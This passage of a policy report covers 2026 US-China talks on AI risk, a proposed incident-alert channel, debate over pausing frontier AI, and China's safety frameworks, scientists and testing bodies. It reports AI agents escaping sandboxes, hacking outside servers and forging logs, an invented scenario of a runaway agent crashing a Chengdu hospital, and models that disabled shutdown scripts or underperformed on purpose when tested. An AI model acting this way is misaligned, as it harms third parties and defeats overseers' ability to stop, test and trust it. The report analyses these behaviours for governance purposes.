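The disagreement about the dialogue's purpose may matter more. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If a Chinese delegate suggested taking a shared definition of an AI incident to the United Nations, Kratsios would presumably object even if he liked the definition.

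On 29 September, four days after the visit ended, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. The remark, reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, is the closest thing in the 2026 record to an outright American refusal. But Trump did not cancel the dialogue or the channel, and in its text the White House had promised an exchange of views, not joint governance. McGuire, who favours talks limited to safety, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

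### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences.

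In May he had talked mainly about keeping models away from non-state actors. By November he wanted officials to compare testing, which is very close to what Singer and Sheehan had recommended. But he was describing what he expected, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour of formal talks, followed by an unplanned lunch. The written promises about AI come from the Chinese account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* points out that this account doesn't mention the new American chip rule. The American version came from Trump and from Bessent, who described the understanding on military decisions.

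Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He and Xi had therefore agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, which it was compared with September. Before the announcement, growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, which might explain some of the change.

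The remark is weak evidence of a settled position, because Trump wanted some guardrails in May, none in late September and some again in November. On the day he met Xi, he told the Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that nobody should stifle it, but also that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. His officials have been more consistent. Bessent, for example, has supported narrow talks since May.

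### Did the officials meet in November?

Neither government has announced a November session of the AI dialogue. Coverage of the Shenzhen summit mentions no separate AI talks between officials, no list of delegates and no AI readout. Officials may still have met, but the two governments publicised other meetings that month. The Pentagon reported the crisis communication talks of 2 and 3 November, and UA.News names the officials who led each side. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November.

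The two governments may also count the summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times took the White House's September text to refer to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the November exchange consisted of two presidents and their advisers talking about AI for part of an afternoon, which is hardly enough time to compare methods of testing models.

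Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable if they build institutions that reduce "the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". Trade was ahead of AI by that measure in November, because the trade board had met and was setting up a working group on agriculture.

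### How the incident channel could work

The published agreement on the incident channel is one sentence long. The White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what notice each side would have to give the other. The Straits Times described the position in November more cautiously, as an agreement in principle "to explore" a way of sharing information.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about an accident that a company has kept to itself. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident. Each would also need some technical staff for the job, who could work in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

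Analysts disagree on which AI incidents would meet the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of any incident involving nuclear command and control should quickly reach both presidents.

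Negotiators could borrow from China's scale for rating AI incidents. In September 2025, China's main standards body for AI safety published guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity, based on the services and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Companies must notify regulators of significant incidents. But AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and none to loss of control, so a Chinese company whose AI agent escaped might not know how to classify the incident.

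Staffing could determine whether the channel lasts. Bessent negotiated it, but the Treasury doesn't test AI models, and he will probably leave office with Trump, if not before. The Geneva dialogue ended when the people who ran it left. A permanent duty office with technical staff would be more likely to survive a change of government, and its Chinese counterparts would know whom to call at any hour.

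### An escaped agent

The following case is invented, but it resembles the Hugging Face attack and a later breach of an Australian government health data portal, which Australia blamed on an OpenAI agent.

An American company tests a new agent over a weekend. The agent is meant to attack a mock network, but it finds a way onto the internet and enters the servers of a hospital in Chengdu, only to get more computing power. The extra load crashes the hospital's booking system, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

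The hospital will probably notice the intrusion before the company does. Chinese investigators will see that it comes from rented servers in Virginia, while the company's engineers may not look at the test until Monday. So both governments would need to be able to use the channel to ask about an incident as well as to admit causing one. The most useful first message might come from China, asking whether the Americans know anything about those servers.

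Once the company finds out about an incident, its lawyers may prefer to wait before telling Washington. If the company isn't required to report it, American officials could spend two days truthfully telling Beijing that they know of no incident. Chinese officials would later find it very hard to believe that the Americans hadn't known.

Triolo's suggestion would have the Americans call as soon as they learned that the agent had entered a Chinese server, while Chan's would have them call only once the hospital was in trouble. A low threshold means many calls about trivial break-ins, and the people on duty may stop taking them seriously. But if the threshold is high, the Chinese will have already decided who attacked them by the time the first call comes.

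The Chinese will want to know how many copies of the agent are running, how to recognise them and which software flaw they used. The Americans can easily hand over a list of server addresses. The flaw is harder to share, because the Chinese military could use it against somebody else, but the hospital can't fix it without knowing what it is. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects such sensitive information.

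Beijing also has to believe the explanation. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao and Sun work, has warned that governments could easily misinterpret an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. Chinese officials would have reason to be suspicious, because an American spy caught in the hospital's network would also have good reason to blame a runaway agent. The company's logs might settle the matter, but the agent could have forged them, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Chinese experts would be better able to judge if they had already studied a real case. For a similar reason, the Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on Hugging Face, though it isn't known whether they did.

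Public accounts don't specify what either side must do after an alert. The Americans might have to shut the agent down within hours, send updates until it was gone, keep the logs for Chinese investigators or pay the hospital. The Chinese might have to refrain from attacking the servers in Virginia while the Americans dealt with them. A channel without such duties could still prevent a panic, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent.

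A harder case would be one in which someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese open model, uses it to build an agent and loses control of the agent, which then attacks a power company in Texas. The Chinese developer may know nothing about this, and Beijing could fairly say that it had nothing to report. The United States would still want the developer's help in understanding the model. It would contact Brazil under a rule based on where the agent was running, but China under a rule based on who trained the model.

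### "The Chinese won't pause"

An alert channel is for accidents that have already happened. To prevent them, some people want the two countries to slow down the development of frontier AI, and the administration has rejected this. Spelled out, Bessent's argument of 8 September is roughly this:

1. If the United States pauses and China doesn't, China will catch up or take the lead.
2. China won't pause.
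3. So the United States can't pause.

Trump gives a similar reason, saying that the two countries can't easily agree on guardrails while they compete. Both men also worry about harm to American industry, and Bessent told CNBC in May that the government didn't want to "stifle innovation".

The first step is fairly plausible. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", but McGuire estimates the lead at only about eight months, and a year-long American pause could erase it. A very short pause would shrink the lead much less, but it would also give safety researchers less time.

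The second step is a prediction about what China would do, and it covers two different situations. China might well carry on if the United States paused alone, but it might respond differently if Washington offered a joint pause that both sides could verify. Bessent's argument is good against a unilateral pause but has little bearing on a joint one. The Center for American Progress points out that his reasoning depends on China's refusal, so Chinese willingness could in principle change his mind. It also acknowledges that the American position might not change whatever Beijing said.

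Nobody in the administration is known to have asked Beijing whether it would pause. The prediction that it won't may therefore be self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials can just as easily say that the Americans won't pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks Washington has more influence than this implies. In her view, a "huge way" to influence China is to show it honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it.

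The American record also doesn't quite fit the claim that the United States can't pause. In 2026 Washington took two frontier models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their agents hacked outsiders. Neither the government nor the companies waited for China. The interruptions were short, and the companies largely restarted once they had stronger safeguards. They show that a brief pause for a specific reason is possible, but not that Washington could halt the industry for a year.

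Two of the American companies that Trump wanted to protect, OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for something like what he was refusing. They endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say how to do this. The two companies may have had mixed motives, since a slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead.

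The best defence of Bessent's position is that nobody has shown how to check a joint pause. If American inspectors couldn't tell whether a Chinese data centre was training a frontier model or running a shopping website, Washington would be relying on Beijing's word. This is a serious objection to signing an agreement now but a weaker one to discussing it, because the two sides could start by asking what evidence each would need.

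### What has been agreed

The table lists what the two governments agreed to or announced in 2026. It separates commitments that both put in writing from those known only from one side's text or from spoken remarks.

| Commitment | Date | Written source | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | May, confirmed in September | Both governments, in September | Agenda and members |
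| Another exchange in or by November | September | Both governments | Whether officials held a separate session |
| Incident channel | September | Both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers and what follows |
| Comparing tests of advanced models | November | None from the talks; Bessent's prepared speech states it as an expectation | Whether China has agreed |
| Greater cooperation on AI | November | China only | What kind |
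| Human involvement in military decisions | November | None; Bessent described it | Which decisions |
| "Joint guardrails" | November | None; Trump announced them | Almost everything |

The two governments have committed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised in writing to test a model, hold one back or slow its development.

"Refused" is a poor description of the American response in this period. In 2025, Washington ignored AI in its dealings with Beijing, which had made one vague remark and no known request. It accepted a dialogue in May 2026, but was slow to start it or couldn't get Beijing to start sooner. It then proposed the incident channel itself. The Trump administration has most clearly refused a slowdown, which China is not publicly known to have requested.

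## What the Chinese state says and does about catastrophic AI risk

Beijing's response to an American proposal for a joint slowdown would depend partly on how worried China's leaders are about AI. Sceptics think that when Chinese officials talk about AI safety, they mean censorship, social stability and national security. Others reply that since 2024, official Chinese documents have discussed AI escaping human control. Both sides can find plenty of quotations to support their view because the Chinese state publishes a lot on the subject.

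China has many speeches and plans about extreme AI risk but almost no binding rules. Speeches are the weakest evidence of how seriously the state takes the risk, because they don't require anyone to act. Plans are better evidence because they at least give officials work to do. Binding rules are the strongest evidence because they can delay a product or cost a company money if a regulator enforces them.

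### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo says China puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Both are stock phrases that use *anquan* in Chinese, translated as "security" in the first and "safe" in the second.

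China's main standards body for AI safety is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models that deceive their testers as an "inherent" risk of AI, along with certain countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips. Either can threaten *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, though most Americans would call deception a safety problem and export controls a trade policy. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean analysis, the framework also covers information that threatens the state's ideology, and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty.

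The word therefore proves little by itself, and it is more useful to look at which dangers a text names. When China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI *anquan* in September 2026, he warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That could be catastrophic, but his concern was what foreigners might do with AI.

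### What leaders have said

At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That comparison could apply to almost any kind of AI accident, not only a catastrophic one. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Reuters' sources later named Ding as a possible leader for China's side in the AI talks.

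On 25 April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. He told them AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. The official summary gave more space to making China self-reliant in chips and software than to the risks.

The Politburo remarks had some effect on the bureaucracy. In its 2026 framework, TC260 repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and puts it under a principle about preventing loss of control.

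In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that the authorities should pay close attention to "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks from AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 uses both terms as categories of risk. Intrinsic risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment. Derivative risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly its escape from human control. Xi's remarks therefore cover loss of control, but also many other risks.

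The official summary of the Shanghai speech puts more weight on development. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026), Xi announced three practical measures, all meant to help other countries, especially poorer ones, develop and use AI.

Less senior officials have been more specific. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems. Her remark appears in The Standard's version of the same Reuters report, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done something very similar to Hugging Face in July, so she was probably reacting to that incident as well as repeating Xi.

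Officials seem to mention weapons less often. An arms control white paper from November 2025 described the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as an increasingly prominent risk. According to AI Safety in China, this was apparently the first document directly from the central government to highlight the problem. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues didn't mention dangers from AI. The government may have included the chemical risk simply to publicise a workshop on the subject that China had recently co-hosted. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had since raised biological risks from AI too.

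### Plans and the safety framework

In July 2024, in a long decision on reform, the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public safety, alongside food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The decision deals with online content elsewhere, so the call probably isn't only about censorship.

The national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan count AI among the fields in which China must strengthen its national security. They also call for better laws and ethical rules on AI, and for its use throughout the economy. A local official could not learn from either document what an AI emergency would look like. Neither mentions loss of control, and TC260's 2025 emergency guidelines, which might have been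 expected to, don't either.

TC260's safety framework covers catastrophic risk in much more detail. The committee has published a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The official announcement of the latest version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists two bodies that work for the regulator among the drafters, so the framework is a fair guide to what the regulator's experts think.

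| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities from testers and breaking into real systems; a warning about AI that improves itself |

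The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the 2025 principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The regulator's decision to publish this suggests that it is concerned with more than censorship.

The 2026 version is less speculative than the earlier ones. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes models that edited or disabled a shutdown script to finish their task, and others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt models and to trust safety tests. In the preface, it says that AI is beginning to speed up its own progress, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that progress could exceed human foresight and control.

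The framework also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But the same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It isn't clear what the framework would recommend if a very profitable model failed a safety test.

The framework isn't law, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring the framework itself. The Carnegie Endowment calls the 2025 version a useful sign of how China's AI policy community thinks, and says it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who discussed the 2026 version on state television, described it as a measuring stick that regulators could use when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company might therefore follow it to stay on good terms with the regulator.

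In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. It ranked leaks of private data from chatbots higher.

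CAICT's ranking is strong evidence that China's government is not urgently preparing for a machine takeover. But the ranking came before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, and CAICT has since given such risks somewhat more attention. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. According to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

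### What companies must do before release

China's main binding rules on generative AI date from August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the Chinese public. An accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and when people check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable.

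Such tests could catch a chatbot that gives instructions for making nerve gas, since the standard covers terrorist and other illegal content. But they don't measure how much the model would help a biologist trying to make a weapon. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that resists shutdown or escapes from its test environment. CAICT itself has observed that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

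The 2023 rules also apply only to services for the public. If a Chinese company builds a model that is excellent at virology and uses it only in its own laboratory, the rules don't apply, although the model could escape from there as easily as from anywhere else. If the company turns the model into a public chatbot, it has to test the answers. Its duties are less clear if it puts the model online for anyone to download. According to Concordia AI, two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, say China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread.

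Newer measures haven't filled this gap yet. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI but, according to AI Safety in China, created no new binding duties for developers. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's misbehaviour. Reuters mentions no penalty for developers who don't.

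China apparently has no binding rule that makes developers test for biological misuse or loss of control. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, a regulator, said publicly that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. State radio's website, 央广网, published his remark in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

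A working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026 could change this. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked for work on "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published a few days later included agent safety and guardrails but didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

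China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would be the world's first such standard. If the standard covers agents that escape from tests, it could be China's first binding rule on a form of loss of control.

It is less certain that China will pass a general AI law. The government announced one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one group drafting a model law, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of high-risk AI. He cites scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Scholars don't make Chinese law, and Zhou admits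 they disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

The state can act firmly when it wants to. In the spring of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration removed more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against abuses such as fake nude images and unregistered services. CAICT's tests of dangerous abilities don't seem to have had similar consequences. In November 2025 CAICT published results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts got working attack code from them in 32.7 percent of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk. AI Safety in China mentions no order to fix or withdraw either model.

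### The push to use AI everywhere

The government's eager promotion of AI is the strongest evidence that officials are not deeply concerned about catastrophic risk. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and other smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials who must meet these targets will be reluctant to delay an agent because of a danger that CAICT calls unlikely.

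Beijing also supports the open release of AI models. In July 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman praised DeepSeek and Qwen by name for making AI cheaper and more accessible, especially for developing countries (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026*, 2026). In September Xi proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of emerging economies (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

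TC260 recognizes that open release makes some extreme risks harder to control, because users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and nobody can fix every copy once people have downloaded it. If a Chinese company discovered that a model it had already published could help someone make a virus, it couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded.

There are reasonable arguments for openness, however. Outsiders can inspect open models and use them for defence. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to check how their safety mechanisms work. Beijing may believe that openness makes AI safer, but it would have commercial and diplomatic reasons to promote Chinese models even if it didn't.

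### The response to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger", and he wanted Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. Amodei added that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

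Two days later, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the proposed slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

The translation "fear-mongering" may mislead English readers because it suggests that Guo was dismissing fears about AI. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that he objected to the spread of "threat narratives", which is closer to his Chinese words. That phrase could equally refer to Amodei's claims about China, which were part of the question.

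Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify, and to say how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Guo replied on 15 September that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", it was all the more important to adjust regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to TC260's framework, released the day before, but did not address biological weapons. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he added, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

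State media were more hostile. In editorials quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China Daily called the American executives' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Guo neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown, but treated the speed of AI development as a reason for better safeguards. So Beijing's public position is that countries should manage the risks under rules they all agree on while AI keeps developing.

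This gives only weak support to Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down while Washington kept China behind, and any Chinese government would have disliked that combination. OhmyNews concludes that Beijing's real objection was to particular American companies writing the rules. Beijing has not publicly said how it would respond to a pause that bound both countries equally.

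Chinese experts have considered stopping AI in an emergency. In November 2025, a World Internet Conference report co-led by a Chinese scientist proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, so its officials had probably seen the proposal. But official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risks.

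### Rising concern or rhetoric?

Analysts interpret this record differently. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements as signs that Beijing could support international controls. They include China's 2023 governance initiative and the Bletchley declaration, neither of which is binding. MIRI is an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It wants an international agreement, so it has a reason to read these statements optimistically.

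ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that sceptics expect Beijing to use AI talks as a "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. It also says that AI safety has risen on China's policy agenda as the technology has advanced, which could be true even if the sceptics are right.

Some observers of Chinese policy find less interest in extreme risk in China than the official documents suggest. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that people in China's AI industry were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Many Chinese experts still thought China was ahead on regulation and asked why Washington kept presenting itself as the leader on safety.

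Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Reuters found that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable. Around the time of the May summit, Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that safety had moved up Beijing's agenda but that its leaders hadn't made up their minds.

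Sheehan's view fits the evidence best. Official concern in China extends beyond censorship, because the regulator's experts have written about loss of control in more detail every year since 2024. But this concern hasn't changed what developers must do before they release a model. Sceptics can fairly point out that China regulates quickly when it feels threatened. Its rules on chatbot content took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, but it still had no binding rule on loss of control two years after the first framework warned about it.

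The best reply is that the danger was hypothetical for most of that time. Chatbots could already say forbidden things in 2023, but agents that could break out of a test and attack a real company appeared only recently. The Cyberspace Administration also seems to normally start with voluntary documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that since issuing its generative AI rules, the regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding ones and has worked through TC260 instead.

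The mandatory standard on agents will be a good test of whether the state's concern about catastrophic risk is rising. The case that it is will be much stronger if the standard requires companies to check that they can shut an agent down, covers agents still in internal testing and lets a regulator stop a release. A standard that deals mainly with data leaks and forbidden content would make the sceptics' case much stronger instead. An AI law that included Zhou Hui's proposed power to suspend development would be even better evidence of concern than a strict standard on agents.

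The most convincing evidence that the Chinese state acts on catastrophic AI risk would be a regulator making a Chinese company hold back a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it kept escaping its sandbox. A large fine for skipping tests of these dangers would be nearly as convincing. Nobody has reported either. The US government, by contrast, took two American models off the market for weeks in 2026. Chinese regulators could be doing something similar in private, for example by refusing to register a model, so the lack of known cases isn't conclusive.

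By late October 2026 China had introduced its own AI export controls, although Concordia AI doesn't think they will end open releases. If Beijing used them to stop a company from publishing a model on *anquan* grounds, it might only want to keep good technology away from Americans. The test would be whether the company could still offer the model to customers in China. A model that helps people make viruses is as dangerous there as in the United States, so a government worried about that would restrict it at home too.

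## What Chinese developers and scientists do about catastrophic AI risk

China has no known binding rule requiring developers to test for biological misuse or loss of control, so this work is largely voluntary. Several of the country's most respected scientists have warned publicly that AI could end humanity or escape human control, and some Chinese laboratories test for these dangers. Most companies that build China's frontier models have said very little publicly about whether they do such testing.

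### The scientists

Andrew Yao, who leads Tsinghua University's College of AI, has given the bluntest warning. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The conference is state-backed, so he evidently didn't think the subject was taboo in China and wasn't just being polite to Western colleagues. Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, which gives Yao standing but no power over any company.

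Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is less dramatic and more closely involved in policy. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms called for keeping AI always under human control, and Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai five years later. In 2024 Xue co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

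Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level body that, according to Singer and colleagues, appears to test Chinese models.

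Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, has the most direct influence on technical rules because he chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards body. He has asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, a much milder statement than Yao's warning. Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua scientist, was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

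Zhou and Zhang also served with Yao and Xue on the steering committee for the research priorities agreed in Singapore in 2026. There, Bengio and colleagues ask for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for clear red lines on abilities that undermine human control. Zhou and Zhang must therefore think loss of control deserves research, but their committee work doesn't show how likely they think it is. Yao, by contrast, has said what he expects if people do nothing.

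This section discusses these five because they are prominent and have worked on AI safety. They are not representative of Chinese AI researchers as a whole. Singer and colleagues describe the people behind China's AI safety association as a minority in a policy debate that is mostly about development and competitiveness.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

That association, known as CnAISDA, debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name, which translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, puts development before safety. The English name reverses the order, perhaps because the founders wanted each name to reassure a different audience.

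The coalition's members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the same ministry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration or to argue for development among the safety experts.

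Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in other countries. It differs a great deal from the British institute, which started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. In June 2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Fu said the government supported it but did not say which part of the government or with how much money.

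Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association mainly represents China abroad. It has no known power to demand a model from DeepSeek or delay a release. If a member found that a new model could help someone make a virus, the member could tell the developer and the ministries but would have to rely on them to act.

Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably backed the association mainly to get a seat at international meetings, and the association's lack of a budget suggests the same. Bureaucratic rivalry may also have played a part, since several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's safety institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing one.

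CnAISDA has been plain about extreme risk. Its launch document calls for scientists and governments to agree in advance on when an AI system should set off an alarm because it could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contains nothing so specific. In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI.

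CnAISDA is an obvious place for the United States to send questions about testing. Cooperating much beyond that would be awkward because one of its members, the Beijing Academy, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American officials might need legal advice on what they could share with it.

### Tests for extreme risks

The Shanghai AI Lab has done some of the most relevant technical work. It wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing extreme risks, and has used it to evaluate frontier models in seven areas:

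- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that a model carries out without human control;
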